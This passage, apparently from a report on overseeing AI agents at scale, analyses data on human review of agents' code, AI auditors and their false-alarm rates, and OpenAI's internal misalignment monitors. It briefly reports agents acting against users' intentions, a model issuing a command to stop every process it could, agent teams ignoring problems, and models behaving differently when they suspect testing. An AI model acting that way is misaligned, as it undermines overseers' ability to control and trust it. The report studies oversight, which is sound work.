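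*Positive impact of an SSG* (Migues, 2009), a mailing-list post by one of the survey's authors, put the average at a little under 100 developers and testers per specialist. Once the survey covered 26 companies, InformIT, a publisher's website, reported 1.13 specialists per 100 developers. Later figures did not rise steadily. Global Security Mag's *BSIMM3 Release Doubles Software Security Measurement Data and Includes Measurements Over Time* reports that the 2011 edition found two per 100 at leading companies, but ADTmag's *BSIMM-V* gives 1.4 per 100 for 2013. *Four Software Security Findings* (McGraw, 2016) reports one specialist for every 75 developers, and Synopsys' *BSIMM10 by the numbers* reports one for every 73 in 2019.

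These figures are averages of each company's ratio, and such an average can differ greatly from the ratio for all the companies combined. Suppose one company has 2 specialists for 20 developers and another has 10 for 10,000. Their ratios are 10% and 0.1%, which average about 5%, or one specialist for every 20 developers. Combined, the two companies have 12 specialists for 10,020 developers, or one for every 835.

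McGraw's data show the same effect. The 78 companies had 1,084 specialists and 287,006 developers in total, or one specialist for every 265 developers. Individual companies ranged from one for every six to one for more than 3,000. The average of one for every 75 is uncertain, because the article also gives it as 1.51%, or one for every 66.

Later editions count security champions as well as specialists, which makes security staff appear to have tripled since 2019. Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025) reports 11,100 "security professionals" for 270,000 developers, or one for every 24, compared with one for every 73 in 2019. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) gives the same total and divides it into about 3,600 specialists and 7,500 champions. The specialists alone came to one for every 75 developers.

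| Year of source | Developers per specialist, average of companies' ratios | Developers per specialist, all companies together | Developers per specialist or champion, all companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Just under 100, including testers | Not given | Not given |
| 2011 | 50, at leading companies | Not given | Not given |
| 2013 | 71 | Not given | Not given |
| 2016 | 75 | 265 | 90 |
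| 2019 | 73 | Not given | Not given |
| 2023 | Not given | 75 | 24 |

The 75 in the last row is comparable to the 265 in the same column, but not to the earlier averages, which were calculated differently and match it only by coincidence. The drop from 265 to 75 suggests that specialists became much less scarce between 2016 and 2023. The average security group doubled from 14 people to 28, while the average number of developers per surveyed company fell from about 3,700 to 2,100. Some of the change may reflect who took part, because companies regularly join and leave the survey (23 joined and 23 left for the 2023 edition alone).

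The 2025 edition has the same totals for professionals and developers as the 2023 edition, although it covers 121 companies instead of 130. The publisher may have carried the numbers over. The newest edition covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers, according to Black Duck (2026), the security company that now publishes the survey. Its announcement doesn't include the number of specialists, so readers can't calculate a new ratio from it.

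### An observed average, not a safe level

One specialist for every 75 developers is typical of the companies in the survey, but it may not be enough. McGraw, who co-wrote the survey, told ADTmag that it describes what companies do, not what they should do. He uses the data to show a company's board how the company compares with similar ones. This comparison won't reveal a shortage of specialists if all the companies have one.

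In 2009 Pravir Chandra, who had worked on a competing model, raised a related objection in a reply to Migues. He said that the nine companies in the first edition were huge and spent more on the problem than anyone else, so a smaller company that copied them might pay for far more security work than its risks justified. Migues answered that the survey included instructions for companies to adapt its findings to their own goals.

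The same exchange shows how little evidence there was that the specialists were effective. Migues pointed to a magazine interview in which a security chief at one of the nine companies credited security controls with almost $2 million in productivity gains, on development spending of $150 million. Chandra replied that the gains seemed to come from the controls as a whole, so the example didn't show what a dedicated group of specialists had added.

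In McGraw's data, the companies with the most developed security programmes had fewer specialists per developer than those with the least developed. The 11 highest-scoring companies averaged 29 specialists and 10,000 developers, or one specialist for every 345 developers. The 11 lowest-scoring averaged 3.4 specialists and 600 developers, or one for every 176. The top companies also averaged 118 people in their satellites, while the bottom ones had none. If these helpers count as checkers, the top companies had one checker for every 68 developers. But the scores count security activities such as training and design reviews, not flaws in the finished software, so a high score doesn't prove that a company's software is safer.

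One specialist can serve 75 developers because other people and tools do most of the checking. In the 2023 edition, 86% of companies used automated code review tools and 91% had security checkpoints in their development process. Larkfield has fewer deployers per overseer, 20 in January, but its overseers have to review the agents' actions themselves and can check only a fifth of those actions.

### The National Vulnerability Database

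Companies also depend on public bodies to check software. Each reported security flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then add a severity score and a list of affected products to its National Vulnerability Database. Many companies use this information to decide which flaws to fix first.

In February 2024, NIST sharply reduced this work, and unanalyzed entries began to pile up. It hired a contractor in May and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that date. By March 2025, NIST was processing entries at about its earlier pace, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. If analysts had been keeping up with new entries, a 32% increase would leave about 24% of new entries unanalyzed, even if no one left the team.

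In 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in its vulnerability database. It now prioritises flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST considers critical. This makes its analysts' workload more manageable, but companies that use the database may have to assess the other flaws listed there without NIST's help. A company that checks only its agents' riskiest actions makes a similar choice, except that there may be nobody else to check the rest.

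### Who reviews agents' code

A developer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. Someone then merges it into the code or rejects it. Coding agents can open pull requests too. Anyone can see the records of public projects on GitHub, a site where many projects share their code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Only 12,975 of them had any recorded review.

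| Recorded review | Pull requests by agents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in 5,350 of the pull requests, or about 16%. They may have read more, because Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if someone reads it and merges it without commenting. The total also seems to include pull requests that were never merged, so the table doesn't show that 61% of agents' code went live unread. But the researchers count a person as taking part even if the only comment was "thanks" or a command to rerun the tests.

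People took part in similar shares of agents' and human developers' pull requests when both came from the same projects (30.1% and 30.8%). In the projects without this comparison, people took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. How much review an agent's code gets may therefore depend largely on the project.

The kind of attention did differ. Of people's comments on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an agent, compared with less than 2% on pull requests by human developers. A person can tell an agent to fix a failing test without having judged the code. Among pull requests that received any review, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human developers' were reviewed only by people. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain part of the difference.

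*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) did make such an adjustment and found a larger gap. It looked separately at 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, who couldn't change the project's code directly. Human developers' pull requests received an external review in 82.7% of cases, compared with 63.6% for agents' pull requests. After adjusting for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity, the odds of human review were still 64% lower for agents. Duma and colleagues did not separate outsiders from a project's own members, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

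### Fewer unreviewed changes since mid-2025

The share of agents' changes merged without human review fell sharply in late 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests, drawn from the records of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. More than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025, compared with about 12% by February 2026. That was slightly below the rate for human developers' changes, which was stable at about 14%. The share of projects that merged every agent's change without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

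Projects that were willing to merge agents' code unread in the first months later began to review it about as often as other code. This is good evidence that review doesn't have to collapse when projects start using agents. The study can't show why these projects changed. Some may have had bad experiences, and others may have adopted a rule that every change needs a review.

Projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their changes that reorganised existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For human developers, the rates were between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects decide what to review according to how risky each change seems.

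Other studies fit this explanation. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) looked at agents' changes that went live within a minute, which leaves little time for anyone to read them. These changes were smaller than the others, and 7.1% of them touched critical configuration files, compared with 18.4% of the rest. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Projects took longer to review these than agents' other pull requests and merged them less often.

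None of these studies asked people why they skipped a review, and a change can be riskier than it seems. For example, developers often rely on tests to check whether an agent's code works, so a test that passes when it should fail could let many later faults through. It may still look safe to skip reviewing a test, because a faulty test doesn't break the product.

### Whether the reviewer is independent

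The human reviewer on record may be the developer who set the agent to work, so a record of human review doesn't show that a second person looked at the code. Agarwal and colleagues broke down the merged changes in each project by who had reviewed them, then averaged the results across projects.

| Who reviewed the change | Agents' changes | Human developers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
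| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 34.5% in the first row is higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

The table shows agents' changes getting either more or less independent review than human developers' changes, depending on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who started it is an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48% of human developers' changes. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and 25% of agents' changes had independent review.

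The second reading is more useful for the oversight ratio because it distinguishes deployers from overseers. Still, a deployer's check is better than none, and a developer who knows the code well may find faults that a stranger would miss.

A company can easily blur this distinction in its own figures. In January, Larkfield's overseers check 2,000 of 10,000 consequential actions a week, so coverage is 20%. Suppose each of its 200 deployers also checks 20 other actions by their own agents. If Larkfield counted those 4,000 checks too, it would report 60% coverage with no more independent review than before. Reporting the two kinds of check separately would be clearer.

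Review records sometimes don't show whether the reviewer was a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies a financial technology start-up that used its review records as evidence of compliance, although coding agents acted through employees' accounts. If an agent can use someone's account, an approval in that person's name doesn't prove that they read the change. According to the study, GitHub's reviewing agent can approve pull requests, while Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve them.

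### Changes in how reviewers behave

More frequent review may not be more careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months in 2025. It compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. About half of the reviewers approved a larger share in the later half, 28% approved a smaller share, and the rest did not change. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in each person's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

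In the same projects, the approval rate for human developers' pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' changes did not get smaller, which means the later ones were probably not much easier to read.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people review agents' code less carefully once they get used to it. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also cut back most on comments. This fits their explanation, but would also happen if the code had improved, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults approves more and comments less. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study has no measure of code quality, so it can't rule this out.

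The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of the increase could be time spent waiting rather than reading, because waits grow quickly when reviewers have little time to spare.

This finding and that of Agarwal and colleagues can both be true because they measure different things, although Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict, since one suggests stronger oversight and the other weaker. A project can start reviewing every agent's change while each reviewer pays less attention to it. The periods also differ, because Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, before most of the improvement in coverage. A company that tracks only the share of changes reviewed would miss any loss of attention. It could look for one by adding known faults to some changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

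### How developers oversee agents

Public records contain only what people write down, so interviews help show what people do before and during an agent's work. The 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described four kinds of oversight.

Some oversight happens before the agent receives a task, when developers write standing instructions for it or list commands it must never run, such as those that delete certain files. Developers differed greatly in how much of this they did. One constantly revised a file of instructions and called it the most important asset, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives.

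Next, developers ask the agent for a plan, correct it, and split large jobs into small ones that they can test separately. Several did this to save themselves work later, because a small change is easier to read and a wrong assumption is easier to correct before the agent has written any code. It is hard to know how much detail to give. If developers leave out a requirement because it seems obvious, such as security, the agent may overlook it.

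Developers rarely watched agents work. Most never read the agent's reasoning as it appeared, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long running time. This may be reasonable for the small tasks they mostly assigned, but it would be riskier for an agent that works alone for hours or can send a payment before anyone sees the result.

The developers talked most about the fourth kind, reviewing the finished work. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on an accurate explanation of how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is some direct evidence that people match their effort to the risk, which researchers could only infer from public records.

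Developers also took shortcuts. Besides trusting plans and test results, they skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked legitimate. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar data.

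Corrections add to the work. When an agent fixes one fault, it may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. At Larkfield, if one action in ten needed a correction and a second six-minute check, checking everything in January would take 1,100 hours a week instead of 1,000.

These were experienced developers at well-funded companies, who could read code and run tests before anything went live. Office workers who deploy agents may lack both the skill and the opportunity to do this, so their checking is probably weaker.

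### Review time and incidents inside companies

Most of these studies use public projects, where many reviewers are volunteers, but Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers private companies. Faros, which sells software that measures engineering work, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest people used AI tools with the two quarters when the most did.

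| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

With a 442% increase, a review that used to take two hours would take almost eleven. This is elapsed time, including waiting, rather than hours of work. The delay still matters to a company because developers who wait longer for a review have more reason to look for ways around it.

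The 31.3% figure is the increase in merges "without any review", meaning that neither a person nor an agent reviewed the change. Faros doesn't give the share of merges that went unreviewed before or after the increase, and its wording leaves unclear whether the number or the share rose. If the share rose from 10%, for example, it would now be about 13%. If the number rose, part of the increase would reflect more merging. With 16% more merges, a 31.3% increase in the number of unreviewed ones would raise their share by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

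The incident figures are harder to interpret. A 58% rise in monthly incidents and a 243% rise in incidents per pull request would together mean that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but Faros reports that each developer merged 16% more. The measures may come from different groups of companies, since Faros required data from only six companies to report a result. Combining the figures is therefore unsafe, as is treating any one of them as true of all 22,000 developers.

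The comparison also can't show that AI tools caused the changes. AI use grew over the two years, so the quarters with high use were mostly the later ones. Anything else that changed over that period, such as layoffs or a new way of recording incidents, would affect the results too. Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same, and it published only the measures with a statistically significant link to AI use. It also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need to measure these problems.

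Agents working entirely alone opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so they were not the main cause, although developers often used tools in which an agent edits the code directly. By the end of the study, however, agents reviewed 25% of pull requests.

Faros concludes that hiring more reviewers would treat only a symptom, and that companies should improve the code before it reaches review. It recommends smaller changes, and tests that an agent must pass before it asks for a review. These measures would reduce the reviewers' work, but the report doesn't test whether they would reduce it enough, or compare them with hiring. Faros also advises companies to decide which parts of their code need a human reviewer and which an agent can review, and to let no code through unreviewed.

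### Whether less review leads to more harm

The figures on review don't show how much harm agents' code causes, because a change that nobody reviewed may still be good. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) come closer to measuring harm by counting how often someone had to fix a change after it went live. They looked for pull requests that repaired the same code within 30 days, and used people and an AI model to confirm that each one was a repair.

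Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of human developers' changes. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method misses faults that nobody noticed and repairs that took longer than 30 days or involved different files. If people read agents' code less carefully, they may miss more of its faults, which would make agents look better than they are. The study also doesn't distinguish trivial fixes, such as spelling corrections, from repairs to security holes. The data end in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

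The agent that made the original change also opened 70% of the fixes, and people opened 27%. This reduces developers' work, but each fix is another change to review.

The study found no clear evidence that longer review prevents faults. Across all projects, changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review. But when Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes within the same project and allowed for the number of files, time in review made no significant difference. Changes with ten times as many review comments and other review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Review is unlikely to have caused these faults. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and contain more mistakes.

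*Who Approved This?* reports that older research on human developers found that projects with more review tend to have better software. This may be partly because well-run projects do many things well, including review. Review also helps a team understand its code, so the team can repair it faster when something goes wrong.

A company could get better evidence from its own work by choosing at random which low-risk changes get a second reviewer, then comparing the number and seriousness of the faults that appear over the next few months. The random choice would spread difficult changes evenly between the two groups. With a fix rate of about 4%, though, the company would need several thousand changes to detect even a reduction of a quarter. A large software company makes that many in weeks, but a small one might need years.

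## Using AI to audit AI agents

An AI auditor is an AI system that reviews agents' actions and picks out the ones a person should check. When an agent takes a consequential action, such as refusing an insurance claim, the auditor reads the refusal along with the claim and the policy wording, then scores how likely the refusal is to be faulty. The auditor flags actions that score above a threshold, and an overseer reviews only those to decide whether the agent was right.

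The company must decide whether a flagged action waits for the overseer's review. Holding flagged payments can prevent losses, but it also delays correct ones. If a payment goes out before the review, the overseer may only be able to ask for the money back.

### Larkfield's second January

In its second January, Larkfield's agents take 40,000 consequential actions a week, of which 1%, or 400, are faulty. Suppose an AI auditor catches 90% of the faulty actions and wrongly flags 5% of the faultless ones. It then flags 360 faulty actions and 1,980 faultless ones. Reviewing these 2,340 flags at 6 minutes each takes 234 of the overseers' 260 hours.

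| | Random human review | AI auditor, 5% false alarms | AI auditor, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that people check each week | 2,600 | 2,340 | 756 |
| Hours needed | 260 | 234 | 76 |
| Faulty actions caught | 26 | 360 | 360 |
| Faulty actions missed | 374 | 40 | 40 |

With the auditor, Larkfield's coverage falls slightly, from 6.5% to 5.9% of actions, but people find almost 14 times as many faults. When an auditor chooses which actions people check, the share of faults it catches matters more than the share of actions they check.

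If the number of actions grows fourfold again over the next year and Larkfield adds another three overseers, after about a month the flags will take more hours to review than the overseers have. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the overseers could keep up for about a year. Delays would start before the overseers run out of hours, because the flags already take up 90% of the available time, and at that level the queueing formula gives an average wait of 54 minutes.

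About 85% of the flags are false alarms, and that share would rise if the agents made fewer mistakes. If only 0.1% of actions were faulty, the auditor would still produce 2,034 flags a week, but only 36 would be correct. An overseer who dismisses dozens of false alarms in a row may start to dismiss correct flags by reflex.

Larkfield can reduce the number of flags by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more faults. A higher threshold might lower the false alarm rate to 1% and the share of faults caught to 70%. That would leave 676 flags a week and 120 missed faults instead of 40. To get a 1% false alarm rate and still catch 90% of faults, as in the last column of the table, the company would need a better auditor.

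The figures in the table also depend on overseers recognising every fault the auditor shows them. If overseers ignored warnings as often as the developers in the sabotage experiment (56%), they would stop 158 of the 360 flagged faults. With random review and a detection rate of 39%, they would find only about ten.

### How accurate AI code reviewers are

The 90% and 5% figures are invented, and the nearest real measurements come from software. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ByteDance and Ericsson. The other measurements in the table come from *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), an article by a developer who uses AI review tools on open-source projects.

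| AI reviewer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's system (2025) | Comments that were correct | 75% |
| Ericsson's system (2026) | Findings that developers rated correct | 96% of 206 |
| CodeRabbit | Findings that were correct, in a benchmark from early 2026 | About 49% |
| CodeRabbit | Bugs caught, in a different benchmark | 44% |
| Greptile | Bugs caught, in the same benchmark as the 44% | About 82% |
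| Anthropic's Code Review | Findings that Anthropic's engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

Most of these figures measure precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on how common faults are, so a company can't assume it will get the same figure. Larkfield's auditor has a precision of 15% because only one action in 100 is faulty. The same auditor would have a precision of 89% if 30 in 100 were faulty.

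The share of faults caught is more useful to Larkfield. With a tool that catches 82% of faults, Larkfield would miss 72 faulty actions a week, and with one that catches 44%, it would miss 224. But a tool's catch rate varies between tests. CodeRabbit was the best at finding bugs in the benchmark from early 2026, yet found about half as many as Greptile in the other benchmark. Greptile raised more false alarms than CodeRabbit in that benchmark but almost none in an engineer's test on real projects. Osmani therefore advises teams to measure tools on their own code.

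Anthropic's figure of under 1% is impressive, but it depends on engineers marking the findings they disagree with, and they may ignore some instead. Osmani also reports that the tool raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%, so it reached changes that people had been approving with little or no review.

More automated review doesn't necessarily mean less work for people. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of a company where AI tools roughly doubled pull requests per engineer. Automated reviews came to outnumber human ones, but the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

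An AI auditor costs money to run, and more when the work it checks is badly structured. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had a team of AI agents review and fix 465 pull requests, using three models in turn. Their results imply that, for changes of the same size, a typical change to well-structured code cost 22% to 35% less than one to badly structured code. The agents took more steps to review the badly structured code but didn't make more comments. Much of the difference seems to come from the size of the files they had to read.

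### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI uses AI to monitor the agents its own staff run. Ellis's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that, over five months, the system covered tens of millions of agent sessions and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, from fewer than one session in 10,000. The monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes, and two OpenAI teams examined what it flagged, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026).

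At Larkfield's false alarm rate of 5%, just ten million sessions would have produced 500,000 false alarms. OpenAI's experience is therefore good evidence that a monitor can cover a huge volume of work without overwhelming people. It is weaker evidence that the monitor catches most faults, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also send few alerts. OpenAI was also looking for actions by agents that went against their users' intentions or the company's rules, and these are probably rarer than ordinary mistakes.

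Claims about how much a monitor covers need checking too. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its coding agents' traffic at under 0.1%. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) later found several weaknesses in the monitoring, as well as training runs that it did not cover. Both can be true if OpenAI left training runs out of the total when it calculated the 0.1%.

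By October, OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response.

Adding a layer of AI review can save people a lot of time. Suppose Larkfield has a second, slower AI system examine the 2,340 flags, and it dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real faults. The overseers would receive 738 flags a week, which take 74 hours to review instead of 234. This would save 160 hours, but 18 of the 360 real faults would not reach them.

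The main cost of such a system is computing. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This added cost grows with the amount of work the agents do, but a company can buy more computing much faster than it can train more overseers.

Checking actions one at a time can miss faults that develop over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model able to work alone for very long periods could take steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole task, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user. The user is the deployer, so a company that wants an independent decision would also have to alert someone else.

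OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. A company that judged severity only by the damage done could easily overlook near misses like this.

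OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. At Larkfield, a flag would wait 54 minutes on average for an overseer to look at it, so a faster stopping mechanism would make little difference unless it acted before that review.

AI can also find faults that users don't notice. OpenAI had AI judges examine conversations in which users became more negative. These were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain violations of the company's rules for its models, and users seemed not to notice some of the problems. But users' growing negativity is a much weaker signal than Larkfield's auditor, because it only doubles the chance of finding a fault. If the overseers checked only actions twice as likely to be faulty, they would find about 52 faults a week instead of 26.

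### A trial in breast screening

The best evidence on dividing work between AI and people comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other kind, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

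| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Earlier reports from the trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers they detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

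Cancers found between screenings are the closest measure of missed cancers, though some may have grown after the screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but that could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that range is still within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI saved a lot of work without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that it missed fewer.

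Larkfield needs a much larger saving than this. A 44% reduction lets the same radiologists read about 1.8 times as many mammograms, but checking all of Larkfield's actions would take 15 times the hours it has. In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, while Larkfield's overseers would never see 94% of the agents' actions.

Missed cancers are usually discovered later, so the researchers could count them. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the customer may never complain, and Larkfield would then never learn of the mistake. The AI in the trial also examined images of people, while an AI auditor may be checking the work of a model much like itself.

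### When auditors make the same mistakes

Using two auditors can reduce the number of missed faults, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose Larkfield adds a second auditor that also catches 90% of faults and has a 5% false alarm rate, and that the two make mistakes independently.

| Which actions go to an overseer | Faults caught | Faults missed | Flags a week | Hours needed |
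|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that the single auditor flags | 360 | 40 | 2,340 | 234 |
| Those that either of two auditors flags | 396 | 4 | 4,257 | 426 |
| Those that both auditors flag | 324 | 76 | 423 | 42 |

If either auditor can send an action to an overseer, the auditors miss almost no faults, but reviewing the flagged actions takes far more than the 260 hours available. Requiring both auditors to agree makes the overseers' workload easy to handle but nearly doubles the number of missed faults.

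Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second auditor. If the second auditor also can't detect half of the 40 faults the first one misses, it catches 18 of them instead of 36. If it can't detect any of them, it only adds false alarms. Catalini and colleagues make a similar assumption in their economic model.

Osmani argues that when one model writes code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, their blind spots are likely to overlap, especially if the models come from the same family. This is a developer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what is known about human reviewers. In Anderson's experiment, nearly all the spreadsheet inspectors missed the same faulty lookup formula.

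Osmani describes an engineer's test that seems to point the other way. The engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 real pull requests, and they flagged 617 different places in the code. Of those places, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should combine tools that work differently.

The same result also suggests that each tool may miss many faults. If each of the four had independently caught 90% of the faults, more than 99% of the faults would have had flags from at least two tools. So either many of the flags were false alarms, or each tool missed most of what the others found. Part of the gap between that figure and the actual result may come from tools marking different lines for the same fault. The test gives no reason to trust one tool alone, and it doesn't show how many faults all four missed.

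### Work that AI judges badly

AI auditors do best when they can compare an action with something definite. They can compare a payment with an invoice, but it is harder to judge whether a letter to a grieving customer has the right tone or whether a research plan is worth the money.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%.

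Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two scored close to chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. Astra is much stronger than earlier models in many other areas, so a company shouldn't assume that its auditor will improve whenever the model behind it does.

An auditor also needs to be told what to look for. Osmani points out that AI reviewers judge the code they are given and rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. An auditor might likewise approve the answers of the agent that reveals colleagues' salaries, unless the auditor's instructions say that salaries are private.

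Agents may also check less carefully when they work in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams were sometimes less safe, largely because each agent checked less and was more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did.

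This is a reason to make one auditor clearly responsible for checking, instead of asking all of a company's agents to watch each other. Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents working together on a task, so their results don't show that a separate auditor that reads finished actions would become careless.

Another difficulty is that some models now often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

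### Faults that wait for someone to fix them

An auditor that finds more faults also creates more repair work. The average check at Larkfield takes 6 minutes, including time spent correcting mistakes. About one in six of the actions the auditor flags needs correcting, compared with one in 100 in a random sample.

Suppose correcting a faulty action takes half an hour, for example to reopen a claim and phone the customer. In random review, corrections add only 0.3 minutes to the average six-minute check, and judging the action takes the other 5.7 minutes. The same figures give a very different result for flagged actions.

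| Hours a week | Random human review | AI auditor, 5% false alarms | AI auditor, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging actions | 247 | 222 | 72 |
| Correcting faults | 13 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 260 | 402 | 252 |

With 5% false alarms, the overseers would now be 142 hours short every week. Even with 1%, they would run out of time in about ten days instead of a year. Reducing false alarms further would hardly help, because most of the remaining work is correcting real faults.

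Larkfield could have the deployers correct their own agents' mistakes while the overseers only decide which actions are faulty. The 180 hours would come to 18 minutes a week for each of the 600 deployers. This would also give deployers a reason to fix an agent that keeps making the same mistake. An overseer would still have to check some of the corrections, particularly if deployers had another agent make them.

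Conventional scanners already find software flaws faster than organisations fix them, as the growing backlog in Verizon's data shows. An AI reviewer that finds more flaws would add to such a backlog unless it also helped to fix them.

At Ericsson, developers considered only 69% of the correct findings important enough to fix, according to Gullstrand Heander and colleagues. That comes to about 136 of the 206 findings, so roughly a third took time to read but led to no repair. If the auditor also ranked its findings by likely harm, people could deal with the important ones first.

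### Who audits the auditor

Even if people at Larkfield can't check all 2,000 agents, they can check the one AI that audits those agents. They can test the auditor on actions whose faults they already know, and check a sample of the actions it did not flag.

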